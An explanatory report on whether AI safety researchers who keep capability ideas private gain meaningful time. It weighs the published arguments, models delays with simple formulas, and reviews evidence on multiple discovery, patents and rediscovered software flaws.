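# Does keeping AI capability ideas private buy time if others soon find them independently?

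## Why do some AI safety researchers keep capability ideas private?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Researchers distinguish this from capabilities research, which aims to build systems that can do more, or do the same for less money. Many safety researchers believe that capabilities are advancing faster than alignment, and that a very powerful system built too early could do irreversible damage and in the worst case kill everyone. On this view, anything that speeds up capabilities research leaves less time for alignment research.

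Safety researchers sometimes have ideas that would make AI systems more capable. Some keep these ideas private, either by personal choice or under an organization's policy, as at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the London company Conjecture. Others in the community think this achieves almost nothing, because a far larger group of researchers is working on the same problems and will soon have the same ideas.

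In this report, a capability insight is an idea that would make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build if used. Examples include a new training method, a trick that gets more work out of the same chips, and a better way to prompt an existing model. Withholding an insight means deciding not to publish or spread it. Independent rediscovery means that someone else reaches the same idea without learning it from the first finder.

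The waiting time is the time between when the first finder could have published an idea and when others find it and spread it. The counterfactual delay is how much later a given level of AI arrives because the finder kept the idea private. The two usually differ, but people arguing about secrecy often treat them as one number.

Suppose a baker in a small town discovers that dough left overnight in the refrigerator needs no kneading, and tells nobody. After a waiting time of nine months, another baker discovers the same method and talks about it, and soon the whole town bakes that way. How much the first baker's silence delays the town's bakeries in reaching a thousand good loaves a day depends on what limits production. If the limit is kneading, the delay may be close to nine months. If the limit is a shortage of ovens, and new ones arrive a year after her discovery, the delay is zero, because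 everyone knows the method three months before they can make full use of it.

### Where the ideas come from

AI safety researchers keep finding ways to make AI more capable, partly because safety work and capability work overlap. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program. Its makers want it to win, so a version that wins more often is both closer to what they intend and more capable. The post's other example is debate, which a team at OpenAI proposed in 2018 as a safety method. AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge decides between them. Debate also improved accuracy on an image-classification task.

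A more disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the kind they prefer. Some safety researchers see it as alignment work that backfired, because it helped OpenAI turn an erratic text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted. Others doubt that it sped anything up, and a few say it makes models worse at some tasks.

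Thinking about risk can also produce capability insights. To explain how an advanced system might go wrong, a researcher needs a fairly concrete idea of how someone would build it, including what today's models lack and how a developer might supply it. If that idea is right, it could also help someone build the system. Seth Herd writes in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* that alignment researchers avoid discussing such ideas for this reason, and that the debate about alignment suffers as a result.

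### The case for silence

Tamsin Leake (2024) makes the case for withholding most bluntly, in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*. Leake, who co-founded the research group Orthogonal and heads its research, starts from the premise that aligning a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) is much harder than building one. More people are trying to build one than to align one, and they have more money. On this view, what matters is which group finishes first, so researchers should publish an idea only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

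Leake thinks very few ideas are safe to publish, because anyone can use a published idea and more people work on capabilities than on alignment. She also thinks any design for an aligned system is only a few changes away from an unaligned one, so even good alignment research reveals a lot about how to build unaligned systems. For example, she expects companies to use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to advance capabilities faster.

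She then answers the excuses she expects to hear. Some researchers may say an idea is already public, but she replies that publicity comes in degrees. An idea that has spread 85% of the way can still spread to 87%, and most researchers miss some published work that would help them. This is why the waiting time has to include the time an idea takes to spread as well as the time it takes someone to find it. Others may say that one person's work hardly matters, and she answers that even a small push can be in the wrong direction. Calling an idea dangerous doesn't protect it either, because people then know where to look. If researchers ask where they can share such work privately, she concedes that no good channel exists and suggests that they keep it to themselves.

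One of Leake's premises is weak. She suggests, without offering evidence, that people who worry about alignment tend to be more rational and so are likelier to already have the insights they need. Publishing would then mostly help people who don't share that worry. When a commenter questioned whether safety researchers have unusually good ideas, she replied that her argument requires only reasonably good ones. But the more ordinary an idea is, the sooner somebody else is likely to have it, and the less time she can buy by keeping it private. She also softened the post's tone in the comments, saying that she mainly wanted people to weigh the decision to publish, and that theoretical work on which goals to give an AI is mostly fine to share.

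Rob Bensinger had made a narrower argument in 2022, in a post written from notes by his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Soares wanted the organisations then leading the field, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, to stop work that brought artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer until people understood alignment better. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. For those unwilling to stop, he suggested the easier step of doing the work without publishing it. He granted that secret work still brings AGI closer, because information leaks over time, but thought it could do so by much less than published work.

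Soares would also avoid publishing existence proofs, which show that something can be done but not how. Presumably this is because a rival who knows that something works will keep spending on it through months of failure, when it might otherwise have given up.

Soares argues in the post that each result an organisation withholds adds a little to the time available, whatever others do, so organisations don't have to wait for an agreement before cutting back on publication. He disagrees with the common view that this is a coordination problem, in which one organisation's restraint achieves little if all the others keep publishing.

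Both he and Leake value that extra time because they think alignment depends on serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Hiring more people or having a better model to experiment on does little to shorten such work, so they would give up a lot for more calendar time.

Soares's claim about acting alone assumes that nobody else will publish what is withheld. If another team publishes the same result a week later, withholding has gained a week at most. The assumption is more plausible for the organisations he was addressing than for most of Leake's readers. A company that has spent heavily on a large experiment knows something that outsiders cannot cheaply check, whereas a safety researcher with an untested idea has no such result to withhold.

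### The case against

Sceptics start by comparing the number of capabilities researchers with the number of alignment researchers. A commenter replying to an earlier note by Herd observed that capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers by more than ten to one, and that some of them are extremely clever. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay now several years old, gives a more lopsided estimate of perhaps 100,000 to 300. That figure is rough because it relies on attendance at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and many people who attend such conferences don't work on anything close to the most advanced systems. A stricter count would shrink the ratio, but safety researchers would hardly be a large share of the field.

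The commenter concluded from the head count that one alignment researcher is very unlikely to have thought of something important that every capabilities researcher has missed and will go on missing for long. Ideas take a few months to spread, the commenter argued, and independent inventions of the same idea usually come a few months apart, so keeping one private gains little. The commenter's example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Conjecture kept quiet about the technique while others were finding it.

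The commenter also suggested that if a researcher who is not a genius has kept an idea private for more than six months, and has searched the literature for it and found nothing, there is probably a reason nobody has published it. The most likely reason is that the idea does not work.

This is sensible advice about overconfidence, but it overlooks the methods that AI companies keep private. An idea may be missing from the literature because several companies are already using it and have not published it. Withholding the idea would also gain little in that case, and the researcher has no way of knowing whether this has happened. The commenter also offered no data for the claim that parallel inventions come months apart. The ten-to-one head count suggests that safety researchers will seldom be first, but it does not show how much later others will find an idea when safety researchers do find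 it first.

In the discussion under Leake's post, another critic used the same ratio to estimate the most that silence could achieve. The critic assumed that safety researchers are as good at capabilities work as capabilities researchers, and that there are fewer than one of them for every ten. If they all switched to capabilities full time, the field would gain less than 10% in effort, so what they give away by accident while working on something else should add even less. If they all stopped publishing, alignment research might slow by half. The 50% figure was only an illustration, but the comparison is a serious problem for Leake's position. One answer is that ideas are not proportional to head count, and a single technique such as learning from human feedback can outweigh years of ordinary work. That answer depends on whether the technique really had such an effect, which is disputed.

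Several critics went further and doubted that an idea by itself is worth much. Machine-learning researchers see more proposals than they could ever try and don't know which ones work, so they ignore most of them unless strong experiments or a respected name backs them. If that is right, a researcher with an untested idea is withholding less than they think. A researcher who has run the experiments does have something worth withholding, but has already done capabilities research, which Leake's critics mostly agree a safety researcher should not do.

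### Three questions inside one dispute

The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because they are answering different questions: how soon others will find the idea, how much it matters, and what is lost by keeping it private.

The number of other researchers mainly affects how soon someone else will find an idea. Even if a safety researcher is right that an idea will stay hidden for two years, keeping it private could gain no delay, because the idea is minor or because the supply of chips sets the pace. Keeping quiet might still be the better choice if others will find the idea in three months, as sceptics could be right to predict, when secrecy has no drawbacks. An example is a trick that someone found by accident and that no safety project needs. Leake's rule that every small push in the right direction is worth making holds only while the push's benefits outweigh its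 drawbacks.

The positions differ most on the downsides of secrecy. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* describes a community so afraid of speeding up AI that it is becoming unable to act. Leake accepts that alignment would be harder to solve if nobody published, but prefers that to the current situation. The commenter who replied to Herd thinks that researchers who cannot talk freely will not solve alignment in time, and that their silence would slow capabilities by a tiny fraction at most.

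## How much time does keeping an idea private buy?

The delay depends on how long the idea stays hidden, what kind of gain it brings, and how far away the AI level in question is. The calculations below combine these factors, using round numbers for illustration except where someone in the debate has offered an estimate.

### Waiting for someone else to find it

Suppose 20 other teams are working independently, and each would take 10 years on average to find the idea. Suppose also that each team's chance of finding it is the same every month. Each team then has roughly a 1 in 120 chance of finding the idea in a given month, and the 20 together have roughly a 1 in 6 chance. On average, the first team finds it after six months. In general, the mean wait until the first team finds the idea, m, is the average time per team divided by the number of teams.

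Actual waits vary widely around this average. If the mean wait is m months, the chance that nobody has found the idea after w months is e^(−w/m), where e is about 2.718. With a mean of six months, the idea has a 37% chance of staying hidden for six months, 14% for a year and 2% for two years. Because the chance of someone finding the idea is the same every month, a researcher whose idea has stayed hidden for six months should still expect it to stay hidden for another six, on average.

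This casts some doubt on the sceptics' rule of thumb that an idea nobody has published after six months probably doesn't work. A researcher who started 50% confident in the idea should drop to about 27% after six months of silence from the 20 teams, and one who started at 10% to about 4%. The silence is evidence against the idea, but the 4% is mostly due to the low starting point.

Real teams don't think independently, because they read the same papers and hire from the same universities. This affects the wait in two opposite ways. If the 20 teams share so many habits that they amount to only four independent ones, the mean wait rises from six months to 30. But the first team to find the idea probably reads those papers too, and whatever prompted the idea, such as the release of a new model, may be prompting the other teams. If that cuts each team's average time to find the idea from 10 years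 to two, the mean wait for 20 independent teams is about five weeks. Records of multiple discovery give some idea of which effect is stronger.

If a leading company finds the idea and tells nobody, the delay ends for that company's own models, even if the public doesn't learn the idea for years.

### Ideas that give a one-off gain

Some ideas have a level effect, meaning they give a one-off gain, such as cutting the cost of training by a fixed share. Someone who discovers the idea late still gets the full gain. Suppose the field would reach a given level of AI capability in t months if the finder publishes now, and in t + g months without the idea, so the idea saves g months.

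If others find the idea before month t, they catch up completely and the delay is zero. If they haven't found it by month t + g, they reach the level without it and the delay is g. If they find it between those dates, they reach the level as soon as they find it, and the delay is the time since month t.

To get the average delay, consider a moment x months after month t, where x is less than g. The field is still short of the level at that moment only if the idea is still hidden, which has a probability of e^(−(t+x)/m). Adding up these probabilities for every x from 0 to g gives the expected delay:

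expected delay = ∫₀^g e^(−(t+x)/m) dx = m × e^(−t/m) × (1 − e^(−g/m))

When g is small compared with m, this is close to g × e^(−t/m): the gain multiplied by the chance that the idea is still hidden when it starts to matter. For an idea that saves one month, the formula gives these delays:

| Months until the AI level (t) | Mean wait of 6 months | Mean wait of 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 days | 26 days |
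| 12 | 4 days | 18 days |
| 24 | half a day | 11 days |
| 60 | 2 minutes | 2.4 days |

Keeping an idea private long before anyone needs it causes almost no delay, because others have plenty of time to find it, as in the example of the baker whose town was short of ovens.

The delay depends heavily on the waiting time. With the AI level 24 months away, a wait four times as long produces about 20 times the delay. But nobody knows how hard an idea is to find. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, faces a similar difficulty in estimating the value of working on problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the mean wait is six months and a 10% chance that it is five years. The expected delay at 24 months is then about two and a half days, compared with half a day if the mean wait were certain to be six months. The five-year case accounts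 for about four-fifths of the expected delay. A researcher deciding whether to keep quiet should therefore think less about the typical wait than about the chance of a very long one.

The formula also assumes that developers can use an idea as soon as they find it, but they may have to wait for the next large training run to use a new training method. If they need six months to use the idea, they have to find it by month 18 to reach the level at month 24. The expected delay then rises from half a day to about 1.4 days.

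### Ideas that speed up later research

Other ideas have a rate effect, meaning they speed up all later research, as a tool that shortens every experiment would. If such an idea makes research 1% faster and the finder withholds it for six months, the field loses 1% of six months' progress, or about two days. When the field later finds the idea, it speeds up but stays about two days behind where it would have been.

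This delay is the same whether the AI level is two years away or ten. With two years to go, the 1% idea would save the field only about a week in total. Yet withholding it for six months causes about four times as much delay as withholding the idea that saves a month for the same period. For anyone who thinks powerful AI is still some years off, the ideas worth keeping private are those that speed up research.

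Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, guessed in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that his work there from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He called them wild guesses, and he may have a motive to keep them low. But he also guessed that the work put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in that period. If several years of such work moved the date by days, keeping one idea from a less central researcher private probably delays it by less.

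### Failed ideas, leaks and adding up

Most untested ideas don't work. If one in ten would deliver the promised 1%, withholding an untested idea for six months causes an expected delay of a little over four hours, down from about two days.

Leaks shorten the wait further. Suppose an idea would leak after a year on average if nobody rediscovered it first. The monthly chances of a leak and a rediscovery add up to 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so the mean wait falls from six months to four. For an idea that works and speeds up research by 1%, the delay drops by a third, to about 1.2 days. For the idea that saves one month, the delay drops from half a day to less than two hours when the AI level is 24 months away.

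These delays are small, but they add up across many researchers. Soares's argument that every withheld result adds a little time holds in this model. Conjecture's 2023 post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that small accelerations also add up if every alignment researcher excuses one. Suppose safety researchers together withhold 50 ideas a year, five of which work. If each of the five would speed up research by 1% and stays hidden for four months on average, the total delay is about six days for each year they withhold ideas. This is a generous estimate of the ideas' quality, since five such ideas a year would be a large contribution from a small part of the field.

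A commenter under Conjecture's post gave figures that imply a smaller total. They put safety researchers at 1% to 10% of all AI researchers, and guessed that safety work speeds up capabilities about 10% as much as direct capabilities work does. Multiplying the two gives 0.1% to 1% of capabilities research, or between nine hours and just under four days a year. They also thought that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of progress towards powerful AI, with the rest coming from things like better chips, experience with products and newly trained people. That would reduce the upper figure to about a day.

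The weakest of these inputs is the 10% estimate of how much safety work helps capabilities, which the commenter recognised as the main disagreement. Many people in the safety community seem to put the figure at 100%, and at ten times that for good alignment work. At 100%, the total before the last correction would be four to 37 days a year, which is no longer negligible.

Adding up the delays from withholding each idea can also give the wrong total. If two ideas do the same job, withholding one gains no time while the other is public. If neither works without the other, withholding either one causes the whole delay, so counting that delay for both ideas doubles it. A commenter under Christiano's post gave the example of two founders who would never have started their company alone. Giving each founder credit for the whole company counts it twice.

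Even the higher totals are short compared with the delays some people want. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group proposes doing this by slowing research across the industry, and also wants AI companies to be more open.

### Does the field make up the lost time?

Christiano has also argued that slower progress later offsets part of any early speed-up. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he pictured companies spending billions on larger models but only millions on language-model agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task in steps. Companies would leave many cheap improvements to agents unmade until agents looked profitable, and then make them all quickly. Making some of those improvements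 earlier would leave less room for fast progress later.

He guessed that speeding up the field by one day now through better agents slows it by 0.5 days later, an effect called the clawback. He was sympathetic to any figure from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days now, because he expects much more technical work on risk by then, including work on systems close to the dangerous ones.

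Withholding an improvement to agents may gain a day now, but the easy gains remain for others to collect, and the field later makes up half of that day. Let c be the clawback, the fraction of the early delay that is later made up, and v the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net gain from each day of early delay is 1 − c × v. With Christiano's values, this is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Powerful AI still arrives half a day later, but there is no net benefit because the half day lost comes from a period when time is worth twice as much.

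At the low end of Christiano's range, with no clawback, withholding gains a full day. At the high end, with a clawback of 0.9, it does harm equal to losing 0.8 of a day, even though AI arrives slightly later. Christiano was ambivalent about whether speeding up agents was good or bad, and he wouldn't have recommended it as a way to improve safety.

The cancellation also depends on why someone wants the delay. Christiano values time because people can use it to prepare. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* considers a technology that inevitably leads to human extinction soon after its discovery, so that speeding up all progress by a year brings extinction forward by a year. Someone who thinks of AI this way, and doesn't expect preparation to help, has little reason to count later days double, so half a day of delay is still worth half a day to them.

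The two kinds of idea described earlier have very different clawbacks. An idea with a pure rate effect has none, since the field never recovers the lost progress. The clawback is about 98% for the idea that saves one month, with 24 months to go and a mean wait of six months, because the field almost always finds it in time. The formula already accounts for this catching up, so it would be wrong to then halve the half-day delay. The recovered days shouldn't count double in this case either, because the field usually recovers them within a year, long before the period that Christiano considers most valuable.

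Christiano's 0.5 applies only to some kinds of progress. He points out that the average clawback across all kinds must be zero, because speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. He expects the clawback to be positive for software and for investment in machine learning, but well below zero for computing hardware, where a day gained brings powerful AI more than a day closer. On his view, someone with an idea for a better chip therefore has a stronger reason to keep it private than someone with a better way to prompt a model. His reasoning also implies that the clawback for agents shrinks as companies spend more on them, so the 2023 figure may be too high for later years.

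Delaying software ideas could also make a later surge faster. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) uses a simple model in which stores of unused hardware, investment and software improvements determine how fast AI can advance once it takes off. If powerful AI is near, pausing software improvements or increasing investment can raise that maximum speed considerably. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and it concerns a pause across the whole field, which keeping a few ideas private could not bring about.

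A leading company also faces a trade-off between slowing now and slowing later, because shelving a useful idea gives up some of its lead over competitors. *Slowing AI*, a series of posts, points out that the company can't give up the same lead again later, when slowing down might matter more.

### Do early gains compound?

Conjecture argues the opposite, that early gains grow. Progress often follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until the current line of research runs out. Conjecture's graph shows two such exponential curves, and the one that starts slightly higher reaches a "lethal" level of AI much sooner. Early gains grow partly because a better technique makes models more impressive and useful, which attracts investment that pays for further progress.

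Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind, asked Conjecture to write equations and put numbers in them. He noted that the "small" increase in the graph equaled the progress everyone else combined would make in a third to a half of the remaining time. Another commenter calculated that it amounted to a doubling of capability.

The equation for steady exponential growth explains Shah's objection. Capability C grows in proportion to its current level, so dC/dt = kC and C(t) = C₀ × e^(kt). An idea that multiplies capability by 1 + b brings every later level forward by ln(1 + b)/k, no matter when the idea arrives. The difference in capability with and without the idea grows, but the difference in time stays the same. If capability doubles every 12 months, a 6% improvement brings later levels forward by about one month, whether it arrives today or next year.

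In reply, Conjecture said that the graph was only meant to build intuition, and gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment now. If that investment grows at 20% a year, it leads to far more than $2 billion after ten years. The sum would be about $12.4 billion. But if total investment starts at $200 billion and also grows at 20% a year, the discovery adds 1% to the total both at the start and ten years later, which puts the field about 20 days ahead each time.

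Being early does have an advantage in Conjecture's example. If the discovery attracts $2 billion whenever it comes, that is a larger share of the total now than it would be later. Shah questioned why the amount should stay fixed. Even if it does, the field loses only about $0.2 billion in growth when the discovery is withheld for six months, equivalent to a little under two days of progress. Conjecture's comparison looks more dramatic because it compares a discovery now with the same discovery ten years later, which requires the idea to stay hidden for a decade.

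Compounding matters more if growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as capability rises. That could happen if AI systems did more and more of the research. One commenter raised this possibility but didn't work it out. Suppose dC/dt = kC². The time left before capability grows without limit is then 1/(kC), so a 1% improvement in capability cuts the remaining time by about 1%. An improvement made with 24 months left brings that point forward by about 7.2 days, and the same improvement made six months later brings it forward by about 5.4 days. Withholding the improvement for six months therefore delays that point by about 1.8 days, the same delay as if the improvement had sped up all research by 1%. So Conjecture is right that a late discoverer may not recover the whole gain, but withholding a small idea still causes only a small delay.

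Conjecture declined to go further with equations, saying that nobody has a detailed enough model of progress. That may be true, but the lack of such a model is also a reason to doubt the claim that small accelerations have large effects later.

### Which assumptions separate the two views?

The two sides agree on more than their posts suggest. A commenter defending the clawback argument thought faster AI progress had probably been good for safety until about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and bad since then. Conjecture agreed there was a turning point but placed it at GPT-2, a year earlier. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about how progress works.

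The clawback is large only if easy gains are limited or other parts of the process, such as building chip factories and training researchers, take time regardless. Christiano gives the example of AI companies buying every available chip. They get an immediate boost, but the next one has to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. The compounding argument holds only if each gain makes further gains easier and progress doesn't soon run into such limits.

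The commenters' only data on this came from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. One commenter described the group's unpublished attempt to compare two models of technological progress. In the first, progress follows a trend that depends only on time, so a large advance doesn't change what to expect later. In the second, advances come at random and build on each other, so a large advance brings every later milestone forward. In data on AI and other technologies, large advances seemed not to affect the percentage rate of later progress, which fits the second model and counts against a large clawback.

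This evidence is weak because the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the group had done no rigorous statistics. The commenter's best guess was still that faster progress now leads to slower progress later. The commenter thought a third model, in which advances come from a limited stock, was closer to the truth, but the group hadn't tested it because progress in its data wasn't slowing down.

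How investors respond also matters. Christiano thinks that the people most eager to scale up AI are already pushing so hard that extra enthusiasm adds less and less. In the discussion of his earlier post, a critic estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought about $10 billion into AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the release. The critic estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because more of the new money would go directly into building AGI, and partly because there was a small chance that ChatGPT had set off a much fiercer race. The critic called ChatGPT by far the most successful AI product to date, and publishing a safety researcher's untested idea is unlikely to attract nearly as much investment.

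If an idea does bring in money, much of its effect may come from the computing power that money buys. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links AI progress to growth in computing power and projects what happens if that growth slows as OpenAI's plans imply. In that projection, AI systems that can complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrive seven years later than if the current trend simply continued. The experimental evidence behind the model is limited, as the paper acknowledges. If the model is roughly right, it supports the compounding argument for ideas that lead investors to pay for more chips. Withholding an idea that has no effect on investment would achieve less, since computing power sets the pace.

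The last disagreement is about whether the field would have taken the same path anyway. Christiano tends to think that basic factors such as hardware and commercial demand determine how fast AI advances, and that particular ideas and products matter less than people assume. Conjecture thinks the focus on ever larger language models was a historical accident that happened because GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scaling. If Conjecture is right, withholding the right idea at the right moment might have sent the field in another direction, and the delay could have been far longer than the waiting time. But a researcher would have had to recognise that idea before anyone knew where it led.

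## How often do people find the same thing independently?

The delay calculations above assume waits of six months or two years. Sociologists and economists have studied how often people independently make the same discovery ("multiple discovery"), and we can use some of their results to roughly estimate the real wait.

### Lists of multiple discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time (AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*). They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901 (Kelly 2010). Five men each claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas thought the electric railway was inevitable once railways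 and electric motors existed.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in 1961 that such "multiples" are the normal pattern in science. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". He thought that when only one person made a discovery, others had usually been working towards it and stopped when they heard that someone had beaten them. As evidence, he argued that scientists care so much about being first because somebody else might easily get there before them. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

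Merton also pointed to Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who left many of his results unpublished. Others made the same discoveries without knowing about his, sometimes decades later. For example, Cavendish had found the relation now called Ohm's law by 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

Long gaps are common in the lists too. In about a fifth of Merton's 264 cases, the finders made the discovery within a year of each other, and in about a third they were ten years or more apart. Historians even include two geometrical theorems that Pappus found around the year 300 and Paul Guldin found again some 1,300 years later. Even when a discovery is inevitable in Merton's sense, the second finder can come far too late to matter to someone who hopes to delay AI by months.

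Mark Lemley, a patent scholar at Stanford, drew a similar conclusion about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He reviewed the histories of famous inventions, including the telegraph, the telephone and the light bulb, and found that two or more teams had nearly always reached them at about the same time. The exceptions often began with an accident or a failed experiment. If that also holds for AI, others are likely to take longer to find an idea that someone discovered by accident than one that many teams are looking for.

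### Could chance explain the multiples?

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that multiples can be common even if no discovery is inevitable. In his model many people each have a small chance of making a given discovery. If the average number of finders is μ, the chance that exactly k people find it follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

If possible discoveries have an average of one finder each, about 37 out of every 100 have no finder, 37 have one and 26 have two or more. Because finders act independently, there is a 63% chance that someone else eventually finds an idea that one person withholds.

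Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared Simonton's Poisson model with four collections of multiple independent discoveries: Merton's 264 cases, 1,434 from Simonton's searches, 880 from a database of proteins, and 624 that they identified in citation records with the help of a language model. None of the collections fitted the model. In all four, a few discoveries had far more finders than it would predict.

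An average rate of independent discovery therefore describes few individual ideas well. It probably also overstates how long a given researcher's idea will stay hidden, because researchers are most likely to find the ideas that many other people can find too.

### Problems with the lists

Critics say the compilers were too quick to count discoveries as the same. For example, the men who claimed to have invented the steamboat had built different boats. Li and colleagues are generous in another way, since they count papers as independent discoveries of the same thing if later researchers cite them in place of the same earlier work. By that test, Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling found the structure of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953, even though Watson had seen one of Gosling's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model.

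Counting loosely similar discoveries as the same is less of a problem when the question is delay, because withholding an idea gains no more time once someone publishes a different idea that does the same job. Counting only exact matches would make secrecy look more effective than it is.

The more serious problem is that nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries made only once. Without that total, the 148 cases could be most of the important inventions of five centuries or a tiny share of them. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, acknowledged that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. He therefore could not tell how many people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He added that scientists sometimes overlook a published discovery until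 someone makes it again, so an idea can take longer to spread than it takes someone to find.

### Rates in science and patents

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that count multiples as a share of a known total. The oldest is a 1966 survey in which Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether another scientist had ever published their result first. About 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project, so he doubles the 1.2% to get a risk of about 2.5% per project.

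Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from structural biology. Researchers in that field work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their models in a shared database, usually in confidence, before they publish. So Hill and Stein could see when two teams had separately finished closely related work, even if one of them published first. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9% of proteins. Most of the teams that came second still published, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations.

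A study of evolutionary medicine gives a slightly higher figure. Of 3,488 new technical terms that stayed in use, 197, or 5.6%, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is about right here as well.

Patents give much lower figures. Until 2013 the US patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014, or about 0.02% of the successful applications from roughly the same period. Clancy also estimates that inventors reinvent at most 8% of patented inventions over ten years, based on how often examiners used an existing patent to reject a later application as not new. He puts little weight on this figure, because some applicants may have copied the earlier invention, while other inventors searched the records and gave up before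 applying.

Clancy then asks what happens if a scientist drops an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years. If the 2% to 3% instead applies to the two years a project takes, that chance rises to 74% to 82%.

### How far apart the rivals are

When scientists do make the same discovery, they can make it at nearly the same time. On 11 November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, and later published in the same issue of a journal. Michaël Bikard searched the biomedical literature for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cited together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs, most published close together in time and many printed back to back.

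These short gaps are a poor guide to how long a withheld idea would stay hidden. Suppose every project takes a year, and teams drop their work when they hear that someone else has published. Then no two recorded discoveries of the same idea can be much more than a year apart, even if, without the publication, no one else would have thought of the idea for another 30 years. The commenter who told Herd that independent inventions usually come a few months apart may have been relying on such pairs.

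Wars are a better test, because they can stop scientists on one side from learning what the other side has found. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike with each year of war, so the two groups' work was diverging rather than repeating the same findings. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years asking American colleagues about a problem that had stumped him, and then learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

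Important ideas have more people looking for them. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that two teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests, as an illustrative figure, that the chance of someone else finding an important idea might be 10% a year instead of 2% to 3%. At 10% a year, there would be only a 12% chance that no one else finds it within 20 years.

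In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) looked for multiples in physics, meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person or group. They paired papers from the same year that later researchers had used in the most similar way, then checked the 80 most cited of these papers by hand. In 34 of them, the authors acknowledged that someone else had independently made the same discovery. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over several papers. Because the method selects likely multiples, 34 out of 80 is not the rate for all highly cited physics papers, but it suggests that multiples are easy to find among well-known results.

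### Software flaws

The closest measured analogue to a withheld idea is a software flaw that its finder has kept private. Other people are searching the same code, and the finder can record when someone else finds the flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 software flaws that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016, along with working ways to exploit them. It estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year, and that the average time before public disclosure is 6.9 years. The two figures come from different calculations and don't fit together well, because a constant 5.7% a year would give an average of about 17 years.

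Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a much higher rate in *Taking Stock*, published the same year. They used records of more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently at least twice within a year.

The two teams studied different flaws and counted rediscoveries differently. RAND's flaws came from specialists who wanted them to stay useful for a long time, so they had reason to prefer ones that others would miss. Herr and colleagues studied popular products whose makers often pay outsiders to report problems, which attracts many people to the same code. They could also count a second report made privately to the maker, while RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public. The 5.7% therefore excludes any rediscovery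 that an attacker or intelligence agency kept secret.

The Android records also suggest that some flaws are much easier to find than others. About 14% had a second finder within 60 days and 20% within 90 days, but only about 21% did by day 120. Part of the reason the share levelled off is that once makers fix a flaw, nobody can report it again. Nothing similar removes a withheld idea, so the number of people who find it can keep growing.

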